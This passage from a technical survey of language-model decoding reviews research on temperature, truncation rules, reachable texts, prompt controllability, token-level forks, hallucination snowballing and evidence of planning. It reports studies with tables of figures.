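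Nguyen and colleagues withdrew their claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, a number that came from a keyword search with many false positives. On the main question, the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Nguyen and colleagues accept in their revised paper that quality can be worse at high temperatures than at lower ones, and the critics grant that min-p can sometimes help at high temperatures. The two sides still disagree about whether high temperatures are worth using.

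### Which models need truncation

La Rosa measured how much accuracy models lose as the temperature rises, and whether truncation restores it. The study tested 13 open models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, on the same questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, the last of which is slightly above the usual range. The questions came from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Answers were capped at 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro.

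With temperature alone, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. The table shows the six, followed by two of the stable models:

| Model | Accuracy at 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 | Cut off at 0.7 | Cut off at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% | 11% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 33% | 3% | 10% | 92% |
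| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 59% | 33% | 29% | 43% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 47% | 36% | 27% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39% | 41% | 22% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 43% | 27% | 0% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63% | 65% | 60% | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 61% | 65% | 10% | 12% |

At temperature 1.3, the share of outputs that ran to the length limit or contained no recognizable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points across the six models, while the share with a wrong answer stayed level or fell. One output from Llama-3.1-8B began with a sensible plan to use the gross profit method and ended in strings of unrelated words, such as "sediment conduit France called coaching". Among the answers that Llama-3.1-8B completed at this temperature, 79% were correct, the same as with greedy decoding on those questions.

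This is consistent with a higher temperature letting in more tokens from the unreliable tail, especially in long texts. Answers on MMLU-Pro were about twice as long as those on GSM8K, and only two of the models lost a lot of accuracy on GSM8K.

La Rosa ruled out some technical explanations, since Llama-3.2-3B lost 37 points in the main test and 36 when run with different software at full precision. Post-training seems to matter, because Hermes-3-8B lost only half as much as Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same base model. The study did not identify what in the training makes the difference.

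Truncation improved accuracy where a high temperature had made it collapse. Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four levels of numerical precision, scored 48% on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and 7% at 1.3. At 1.3, nucleus sampling raised the score to 16%, top-k to 27%, min-p to 40% and top-nσ to 49%. This order fits the cutoff formulas, since a higher temperature makes nucleus sampling and min-p keep more tokens but does not change which tokens top-nσ keeps. Nucleus sampling reached 38% when it was applied before the temperature. At 1.3, every rule tested also improved three other models that had collapsed, but the ranking varied between models, and La Rosa does not claim that any rule is best.

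On six of the stable models, truncation made no clear difference at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and the largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. La Rosa notes that Ding and colleagues' results agree. In their tests on GSM8K, top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p scored within about a point of one another at a temperature of 1.0, and the scores diverged only above 2. Stable models do collapse when the temperature is high enough. Gemma-3-12B lost about 3 points on GSM8K at 1.3, 43 at 1.7 and 84 at 2.0. Top-nσ prevented a collapse in all three models tested at temperatures up to 2.0.

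The early tests of min-p and top-nσ used temperatures of 1.5 to 3, where many models produce nonsense. The large gains in those tests are therefore consistent with the small differences that Schaeffer and colleagues found between well-tuned rules. Either truncating or lowering the temperature can restore most of the accuracy a model loses at these temperatures.

The study is too small to rule out modest benefits. Each test had 50 questions, with three answers per question at each setting. For the stable models, the 95% upper bound on the largest gain from truncation was 9 points, far above the one-point differences for which Khanbayov and Kurban calculated sample sizes. All 50 MMLU-Pro questions were about business, but a second set from 14 subjects gave similar results for the three models that La Rosa retested, including a 43-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B.

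All these tests ran with the models' long reasoning mode turned off. When La Rosa turned it on for 25 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-8B, one of the stable models, lost 10 points of accuracy between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, compared with about 3 in the main test. La Rosa measured only accuracy, so the study doesn't show how much variety a higher temperature adds or whether truncation preserves it.

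## Which texts a decoding rule puts out of reach, 2020 to 2026

Truncation keeps out bad tokens, but it also makes some good texts impossible. On the toy tree from the first section, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable text is B1, at 0.36. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 keeps only A at the first step, so it can never produce B1. After A, it keeps the continuations with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, which leaves only the texts A1 and A2. Their combined probability under the model is 0.36, the same as that of B1 alone.

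### The condition for a whole text

Let S(prefix) be the set of tokens that the rule keeps after a given prefix. A text x₁, …, xₙ, ending with the end-of-text token, is reachable under the rule exactly when

xₜ ∈ S(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every t from 1 to n

A decoding rule that truncates can produce a text only if it keeps every one of the text's tokens at that token's step, regardless of the probability of the whole text. Suppose that p = 0.95 and that a text contains a token with a probability of 0.04 at a step where the top token has 0.96. Nucleus sampling keeps only the top token at that step, so it can't produce the text, even if all the other tokens are certain and the whole text has a probability of 0.04. But it can produce a text of 1,000 tokens, each chosen from 100 equally likely options, if every token is among the 95 that the rule keeps, although the text's probability is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

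### Words that people choose and truncation removes

*The Truncation Blind Spot* measured how often truncation would remove a word that a person wrote. The study ran five open models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters over human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports. At each position, it checked whether a truncation rule would have kept the writer's next token.

| Rule | Human tokens excluded |
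|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 | 49.5% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.99 | 0.8% |

The first row means that writers chose the model's top token about half the time, and the rest of their choices were spread over a long tail of lower-ranked tokens. The median rank of a human token was between 1 and 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155, depending on the kind of text.

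The models had probably seen much of the fiction and Wikipedia text in training, which would make the exclusion rates too low. None of the models could have seen one news passage, which was about events in January 2026. With k = 10, GPT-2 XL excluded 24.6% of the passage's tokens and Qwen2-7B excluded 14.8%, compared with an average of 15.7% for news.

Truncation excludes content words, such as nouns and verbs, more often than function words, such as "the" and "of". In a separate test with three smaller versions of GPT-2, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words. With k = 50, the figures were 24.4% and 2.7%. Grammar often allows only a few function words in a given place, while many nouns may fit, so the writer's noun can easily rank below the cutoff.

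Rules that set a minimum probability for each token, such as epsilon and eta sampling, lose fewer human words for the number of tokens they keep. A second analysis with the same five models compared them with the older rules:

| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept | Retained mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 50 | 0.92 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 | 0.92 |
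| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 | 0.96 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 | 0.94 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 | 0.96 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 | 0.95 |

When both rules kept about 90 tokens on average, epsilon sampling excluded half as many human tokens as nucleus sampling. But the share of human tokens excluded was close to one minus the retained mass for every rule, and when both retained 0.96 of the mass, epsilon sampling excluded 4.2% and nucleus sampling 4.7%. Epsilon sampling mainly reaches that mass with fewer tokens. Each token kept adds its own probability to the retained mass, so a rule retains the most mass for a given average number of tokens if it keeps the most probable ones, regardless of the step at which they occur. Epsilon sampling does this by applying the same probability threshold at every step.

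Locally typical sampling did no better than nucleus sampling when both retained the same probability mass. At its strictest setting, τ = 0.2, it excluded 54.9% of the tokens in human-written text.

### From tokens to passages

A decoding rule can produce a passage only if it allows every token in it. If exclusions were independent, a rule that excluded 8% of the tokens in human text would leave a 100-token human passage reachable with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The probability would be about one in 50 at an exclusion rate of 3.9% per token, and one in several hundred million at 18.1%.

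Exclusions aren't independent, as *The Truncation Blind Spot* warns. Some passages consist of stock phrases, while others are full of unusual names. Even within a passage, the model may give the first mention of a rare name a low probability but predict later mentions easily. Suppose that half of all 100-token passages have an exclusion rate of 1% per token and the other half 15%. The average is still 8%, but about 37% of the passages in the first group are reachable (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and almost none in the second. Overall, about 18% of passages are reachable, over 700 times the share calculated from a single 8% rate. The true share depends on how the exclusions cluster, which the average per token doesn't show.

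A model that cannot reproduce a passage word for word may still be able to make the same point. If truncation removes the writer's adjective, for example, a synonym may remain. Truncation also removes many tokens that no competent writer would have chosen. The exclusion rate therefore measures how much human wording a rule puts out of reach, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the text a model generates under that rule.

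The missing words may make machine text easier to detect. The study trained simple detectors that used only how predictable a text was and how much its wording varied, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2-7B, replacing nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 with epsilon sampling at ε = 0.0003 lowered the score by 0.14 to 0.16. For GPT-2 XL, the same change raised the score slightly with one type of detector and lowered it by 0.1 with another. In 300 human ratings, texts that were harder to detect weren't noticeably better.

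### How truncation reweights the texts that remain

As the toy tree showed earlier, truncation also shifts the relative probabilities of the texts that survive, because it divides by the retained mass, Zₜ, at every step. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, work out the effect on a whole text. A surviving text with probability P(x) under the model ends up with

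P(x) × (1/Z₁) × (1/Z₂) × … × (1/Zₙ)

The retained mass depends on the prefix, so the product of these factors varies between texts, which changes their relative probabilities. On the toy tree, top-k with k = 2 keeps both first tokens, two of the four continuations of A, and both continuations of B. The retained mass is 0.6 after A and 1 everywhere else.

| Text | Model | Top-k, rescaled at each step | Rescaled once, over whole texts |
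|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| B2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Under the model, B1 is 1.7 times as likely as A1. The last column preserves that ratio, but ordinary top-k sampling makes the two almost equally likely. It chooses the first token before it removes two of A's four texts, so A keeps its full 60%, and the removed texts' probability goes entirely to A1 and A2. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an equally small example in which the more probable of two texts becomes the less probable one.

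The effect can grow quickly with length. If a rule retains 90% of the probability at every step of one text and 95% at every step of another, then over 100 tokens it raises the first text's probability about 220 times as much as the second's. Nucleus sampling limits this because it always retains at least p of the probability, so each step can multiply a text's probability by at most 1/p. Top-k has no such limit when the distribution is flat. In Kempton and Burrell's measurements on Llama 2 7B, the distortion was smallest for nucleus sampling and largest for top-k. The distortion also leaves statistical traces, which *TempTest* uses to detect machine-written text without knowing which model wrote it.

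It would seem better to rescale once, over whole texts, but nobody can add up the probabilities of all surviving texts in a real model. Gareev and colleagues approximated the result with a method called independent Metropolis–Hastings:

1. Draw a text with ordinary truncated sampling and call it the current text.
2. Draw another text in the same way as a candidate.
3. For each of the two texts, multiply the retained masses at all its steps. If the candidate's product is larger, make it the current text. Otherwise, do so with a probability equal to the candidate's product divided by the current text's product.
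4. Return to step 2. After 500 rounds, output the current text.

This cancels the reweighting, because the texts that ordinary truncation favours most are those with the smallest products.

The corrected texts were mostly worse. Gareev and colleagues compared ordinary and corrected sampling on four Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human writing. For the largest model, top-k sampling with k = 100 scored 0.38 and its corrected version 0.06. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 scored 0.51 and its corrected version 0.11. The corrected texts were also shorter and more repetitive.

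The formula explains both changes. Each extra token usually adds another factor above one, so ordinary truncation favours longer texts. In a repetition loop, the next token is nearly certain, so the retained mass is close to 1 and the text gains almost nothing, while less predictable texts gain more. Removing the distortion also removes this accidental protection against loops and very short texts.

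These results seem to conflict with Kempton and Burrell's finding that the distortion worsens the trade-off between quality and diversity. But Gareev and colleagues compared the two versions at the same value of k or p. The corrected texts were much less varied at those values, so a looser setting might have suited the corrected version better. They also used small models, gave them no prompt and had no human judges.

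### Tokens that can never rank first

The model itself also limits what greedy decoding can write. In the earlier softmax bottleneck example, each of the three tokens had one fixed number, and the token whose number lay between the other two could never be the most probable, so greedy decoding could never choose it.

If a model represents each token with two numbers, each token is a point on a plane. The prefix determines a direction, and the token farthest in that direction gets the highest logit. If a token's point is inside a triangle formed by three others, one of the corners is farther out whatever the direction. The same is true in higher dimensions for any token inside the shape that the other tokens enclose. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens "unargmaxable". Greedy decoding can't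 produce them after any prefix. Plain sampling can, because their probability is above zero, but that probability never exceeds one half because some other token always has at least as much.

To find these tokens, Grivas and colleagues took each token and searched for a set of prefix numbers that would rank it first. The search started from the token's own numbers. If a different token ranked first, the search moved to the other side of the boundary between the two and tried again. For tokens that still failed after 2,500 steps, a slower exact method either found a set that worked or proved that none existed.

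None of the seven language models tested had any unargmaxable tokens. The seven included GPT-2, but some, such as BERT, fill gaps in a text rather than write from left to right. Of the 143 translation models tested, 13 had unargmaxable tokens, and all 13 came from one family that represented each token with 512 numbers. Nearly all the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were recognizable word stems. One of these, "erecti", appeared only in odd splits of rare or misspelt words. A translation model can usually spell the same word with other tokens.

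Unargmaxable tokens become less likely as a model uses more numbers per token. With random weights and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expected none above about 30 numbers per token, and practical models use hundreds or thousands. However, their test shows only that some set of prefix numbers would put a token first, not that any actual prefix produces those numbers.

### What a different prompt can reach

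So far, the prompt has been fixed. Changing it changes every later distribution and therefore which tokens truncation keeps. A rare name that top-k would normally exclude may become the most likely token once the prompt includes it.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues studied this in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs. They fixed a piece of text and asked which outputs a model could be made to produce after it by adding a prompt in front. An output is in the "reachable set" if at least one prompt of the allowed length leads to it. This sense of "reachable" differs from the one above because it covers all possible prompts, and they used greedy decoding, which gives one output per prompt.

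The experiment used excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, each paired with a single target token to follow it. A program searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the model's first choice. For the longer prompts it used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that repeatedly swaps prompt tokens based on how each swap is likely to affect the target's probability. The prompts didn't have to make sense.

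| Target token | Share for which the program found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The actual next token in Wikipedia | Over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from all ranks | 46% |

The first two figures hold for all three models tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b), and the third is for Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets the program could reach, those with a low starting rank needed prompts hardly longer than the others did. So a token's probability under one prompt is a poor guide to whether another prompt can produce it.

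These shares are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much a prompt can change the output of a single self-attention layer, the part of the network that passes information between tokens. If the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of a given length can correct it. The largest possible correction grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. The theorem doesn't extend to a whole model, which has many such layers with other operations between them.

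Even if a short prompt can produce any chosen token, it also doesn't follow that one can produce any chosen long text. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens and about 10⁴⁸² texts of a hundred. With greedy decoding, each prompt leads to only one text, so ten-token prompts can produce almost none of the hundred-token texts. Most of those texts are gibberish, however, and a longer prompt can contain the desired text and an instruction to repeat it.

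Users more often want a kind of text than an exact text, so Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, measured a property of the output, such as its length or formality. They call a value reachable from a given start of a conversation if some prompt leads to it, and a model controllable over a range of values if every value in the range is reachable from every start. In practice, they accepted a value if it was reachable from at least 90% of starts.

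They estimated the reachable values by sampling prompts and recording the results. Suppose the property's range is divided into N intervals, leaving out any that a random prompt hits with probability below p. By the same arithmetic as for repeated draws, the probability that m random prompts miss at least one of the remaining intervals is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, regardless of how the model works. With ten intervals and p = 0.05, 104 prompts are enough to find them all with 95% confidence.

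In the main experiment, three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters had to write stories with a requested formality between 0 and 1, as scored by another network. After each attempt, the user's message included the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overcorrected in response to the feedback.

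Covering the range is also easier than hitting a requested value. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for values chosen at random. Most of these tests used greedy decoding, and the broad pattern was the same with sampling.

The guarantees hold only for the chosen prompts, scorer and conversation starts. Cheng and colleagues drew their prompts from fixed templates, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best prompt they could find, however strange. Another prompt may therefore reach a value that the templates miss. Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some prompts produce stories at both ends of the formality scale.

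## How single tokens settle the outcome, 2023 to 2026

Some tokens affect what comes after them far more than others do. Writing "large" instead of "big" rarely changes the rest of a text, but starting an answer with "No" instead of "Yes" can change the whole explanation that follows.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In 2023, chatbots often gave an answer first and explained it afterwards. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that when the answer was wrong, the explanation often contained a claim that the same model could recognize as false. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said it isn't and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

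They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Within each set, the correct answer was always the same:

- **Primes:** whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (always yes).
- **Senators:** whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college (always no).
- **Flights:** whether a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities allows a trip from one city to another (always no).

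| Questions | ChatGPT wrong | False claims it recognized | GPT-4 wrong | False claims it recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |

With greedy decoding, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98% of ChatGPT's answers and 96% of GPT-4's. A network does only limited computation for each token, and theoretical results suggest that this is too little to solve large prime-number and flight problems. The first token is therefore partly a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it.

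Since every question in a set had the same correct answer, the error rates also depend on which word a model tends to guess. A model that always said "No" would get every question about primes wrong and every question about senators right. The recognition rates have a similar weakness, because "no" was always the reply that counted as recognizing a false claim.

Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 hardly changed the results. Truncation can't help either, since it only removes alternatives to the most probable first token. Asking the models to think step by step before answering reduced GPT-4's error rate to between 0% and 7%, depending on the set, and ChatGPT's to between 0% and 28%. Of the 58 errors that GPT-4 still made, 55 involved a false claim that it could identify as false. Reasoning models now write out their working by default, so the 2023 error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

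False claims still tend to follow one another in newer models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After a claim that the evidence supported, the next was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. After an unsupported claim, these rates were 1.08 and 1.71 times as high, which implies about 80% and 50%. The largest model was therefore less likely than the smallest to make an unsupported claim in both situations, although Chakrabarti calls bigger models less reliable. The improvement was smaller after an unsupported claim. Some topics are harder than others, which would produce runs of false claims even if none led to the next. The effect persisted when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, although difficulty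 can vary within an answer too.

A model can also start with the wrong token even when most of its probability is on the right answer. Suppose the right answer has three wordings that start differently, each with probability 0.2, and the wrong answer has a single wording with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the wrong answer, just as it misses B1 on the toy tree. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that this kind of error makes up a growing share of false answers as Qwen and Llama models get larger. In versions trained to follow instructions, the paper's measure of concentration on the first token rose from 0.31 to 0.57 as size increased, while in base models it stayed near 0.30.

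### Forking-path analysis

Outside yes-or-no questions, it's harder to tell which token settled the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find it by trying the alternatives:

1. Generate one answer with greedy decoding. This is the base text.
2. At each position, take the ten most probable tokens and keep those with a probability of at least 5%.
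3. Append each of these tokens to the part of the base text before that position, and sample 30 continuations.
4. Use another model to extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Combine the answers for each position into one distribution, giving more weight to the more probable tokens.

Suppose the next token in the base text has a probability of 0.7 and leads to answer X 90% of the time. The only alternative has a probability of 0.3 and leads to X 10% of the time. Before the model picks a token, the probability of X is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. If the model picks the base text's token, the probability of X rises to 0.9. A sudden jump like this marks a forking token. If both tokens led to X equally often, the probability would not change, however uncertain the choice between them.

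Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, with 30 questions or prompts for each of seven tasks. They used a statistical test to find base texts with at least one abrupt change. They also estimated a survival rate, the probability of getting through the whole text without drawing a token that greatly changes the likely answers. With two possible answers, a change counted as great if it moved at least 42 percentage points from one answer to the other.

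| Task | Texts with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, open answers (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Trivia that requires several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
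| Stories with a choice of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The two measures can differ because a text may look stable as written even though, at many points, the model could have drawn an unlikely token that would have led to a different outcome. Each of these tokens has only a small chance of being drawn, but the chances add up over a whole text.

Some forks were where a reader would expect them. In one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token. There the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, as the actress born on June 19, 1972, and from then on it nearly always gave her as the final answer. In a physics question, the answer depended on whether a number began with 9 (54% probability) or 8 (29%). Other forks looked trivial. In one mathematics problem, an opening parenthesis changed the most likely answer, although the solution didn't need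 the words inside it.

The analysis took about a million tokens per base text, which limited the number of questions and samples. With 30 continuations, an answer with a true probability of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the measured distribution fluctuates even where the true distribution hasn't changed. With 200 continuations, the standard error is 3.5 points.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 continuations per alternative for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 per alternative for two of the questions. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1, resampling the reasoning model at each sentence rather than each token. Most of the fluctuations disappeared, leaving long stretches in which the distribution of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp changes between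 them. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly as independent sampling predicts. Much of the apparent instability in such analyses is therefore sampling noise, although the study did not retest GPT-3.5.

Bigelow and colleagues located the sharp changes and pooled the samples from neighbouring positions in the stable stretches between them, which cut the computation to about a quarter with no loss of accuracy in finding forks. Checking only every 32nd token missed almost all the forks. For the largest changes, which occurred in 21 questions, pooling was slightly less accurate than using the raw samples. Continuations were at most 400 tokens long for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model, so the pattern may not hold for longer texts or open-ended writing.

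### High-entropy tokens

Using entropy to look for forks takes much less computation, because the network already computes the next-token probabilities. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving AIME problems at a temperature of 1. Entropy was below 0.01 for about half of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. With natural logarithms, 0.672 is about the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

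The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose", which often introduce a new step or a change of direction. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues called the top 20% "forking tokens", although they had not measured how each one affected the final answer.

They tested the high-entropy tokens as a group by giving them their own temperature. At each step, the decoding rule computed the entropy and used one temperature if the entropy was above 0.672 and another otherwise. Lowering the temperature for the high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it for the rest. Raising it for the high-entropy tokens gave much better results than raising it for the others, where a higher temperature could produce nonsense.

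This result fits the idea that variety is useful at high-entropy tokens, but the unreliable tail could also explain it. Where one token is nearly certain, most alternatives are mistakes, and the low-entropy group has four times as many positions at which to draw a mistake. The test therefore shows that the two groups need different treatment, but not that a typical high-entropy token decides the answer.

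Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that most high-entropy tokens only vary the phrasing. They collected phrases of three to five words that appeared in many different solutions and guided the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach", and classed every token in such a phrase as a planning token. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

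A list of common phrases also leaves out some important choices. The name "Mia" and the digit 9 determined the answers in the examples above, but neither belongs to a planning phrase. Entropy can also fail to identify forks. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and another has 0.05, the entropy is only about 0.2, far below the threshold of 0.672. Yet one run in 20 takes the less likely token, which may lead to a different answer. Entropy can also be high at a choice between "thus" and "therefore", even if every continuation ends the same way. Resampling remains useful despite the computation it requires because it directly measures the effect on the outcome.

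### Words chosen in advance

Writing one token at a time doesn't require a language model to make everything up as it goes along, even though single tokens can change the outcome so much. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that a next-token predictor could exactly reproduce the distribution of texts by an author who planned every line. To do so, it would need to take the plan into account when computing the probabilities.

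*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated parts of the network with a more readable one, made up of "features" that often correspond to a recognizable word or idea. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing both and strengthening a feature for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it.

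The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the paper mainly presents those successes. It therefore shows that a model can plan a rhyme, but not how often models plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it contains a representation of a later word that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. Being able to predict a later word from the model's internal state is not enough, because a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would be easy to predict but wouldn't need a plan.

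The simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". Qwen3-14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model wrongly chose "a", multiplying those features by five often corrected the error, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Some models therefore choose a word before they write it and adjust the text leading up to it, at least over a distance of one word.

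The evidence for longer plans is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in both rhymes and answers to questions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that in three models, information about the rhyme was concentrated at the last word of the first line and the line break after it, though this alone doesn't show that the models used it. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line.

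*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to repeat the rhyming result with open models and tools. Across seven set-ups and 8,640 generated lines, changing the features at the line break strongly affected the next token, but the effect had vanished six words later and the rhyme did not change. The paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme as they write it. It can't rule out that larger models plan, or that plans exist in a form its tools don't detect. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) adds that rhymes may be unusually easy to study, because models have distinct features for groups of rhyming words. It found no comparable features for code or cooking, so failing to detect plans there would be weak evidence that none exist.

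A model that plans may still not settle on one option before the random draw. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which the user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The model's internal state after that reply depends only on the text so far, which is the same in every run. If the user then asks for the number and gets 7 in one run and 3 in another, the random draw caused the difference. The model may have favoured some numbers over others, but it had not already chosen 7 in one run and 3 in the other.

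A model's answer can also differ from its internal preference. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked an open model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Models usually recommend walking, which is wrong. Before the answer began, a tool that reads the network's internal state reported "walk" 68% of the time, compared with 17% in an unrelated context. But it reported "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive". The samples were small, and the tool's accuracy depended heavily on how Jo worded its questions.

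### A plan that training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan constructed a task that requires planning, which models fail to learn through next-token training. The task uses a graph in which several paths lead away from a central starting point, as in the wheel-shaped graph that Pipis and colleagues used to study loops. The prompt lists the graph's connections in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write the one path between them.

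The task is easy to solve backwards from the goal, because each point except the start has only one connection leading into it. In the forward direction, only the first step is hard, because the model must identify which path ends at the goal before it writes that path's first point.

In ordinary training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the correct answer from a prefix containing all the earlier correct tokens. In this task, that makes every step but the first easy. Once the prefix contains the first point on the correct path, the model can predict each later point by looking up the connection that leads out of the previous one. It can learn this shortcut without learning to trace a path back from the goal. Only the first step still requires that skill, and one token per example is too weak a signal to learn it from.

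When the trained model has to write the path by itself, it picks a first point at random and then follows that path correctly, even when it leads to the wrong end. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that all three models in the original study failed to beat chance, even with two paths. One of them, Mamba, is not a transformer, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

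As in the loop experiments, changing the temperature doesn't help the model choose the right path. With five paths, ten independent samples would include the right one 89% of the time, but something else would have to check which one it was. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success training the model to predict several tokens at once without seeing the earlier correct ones. This removes the shortcut, although it didn't work in every setting. The failure is specific to tasks in which the earlier part of an answer makes the later part trivial. Next-token training does sometimes teach planning, as the "an accountant" results show.

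### Filling in text in other orders

Diffusion language models don't have to write from left to right. The most common kind starts with a row of blanks and predicts a distribution over tokens for each one, using any text already on either side. It then fills some of the blanks, usually those where it is most confident and often several at once, and repeats the process.

A perfect model that filled one blank at a time, sampling from its own probabilities, would produce the same distribution of texts in any fixed order, because the chain rule works in every order. Real models give somewhat different probabilities in different orders, and developers usually alter those probabilities with temperature as well.

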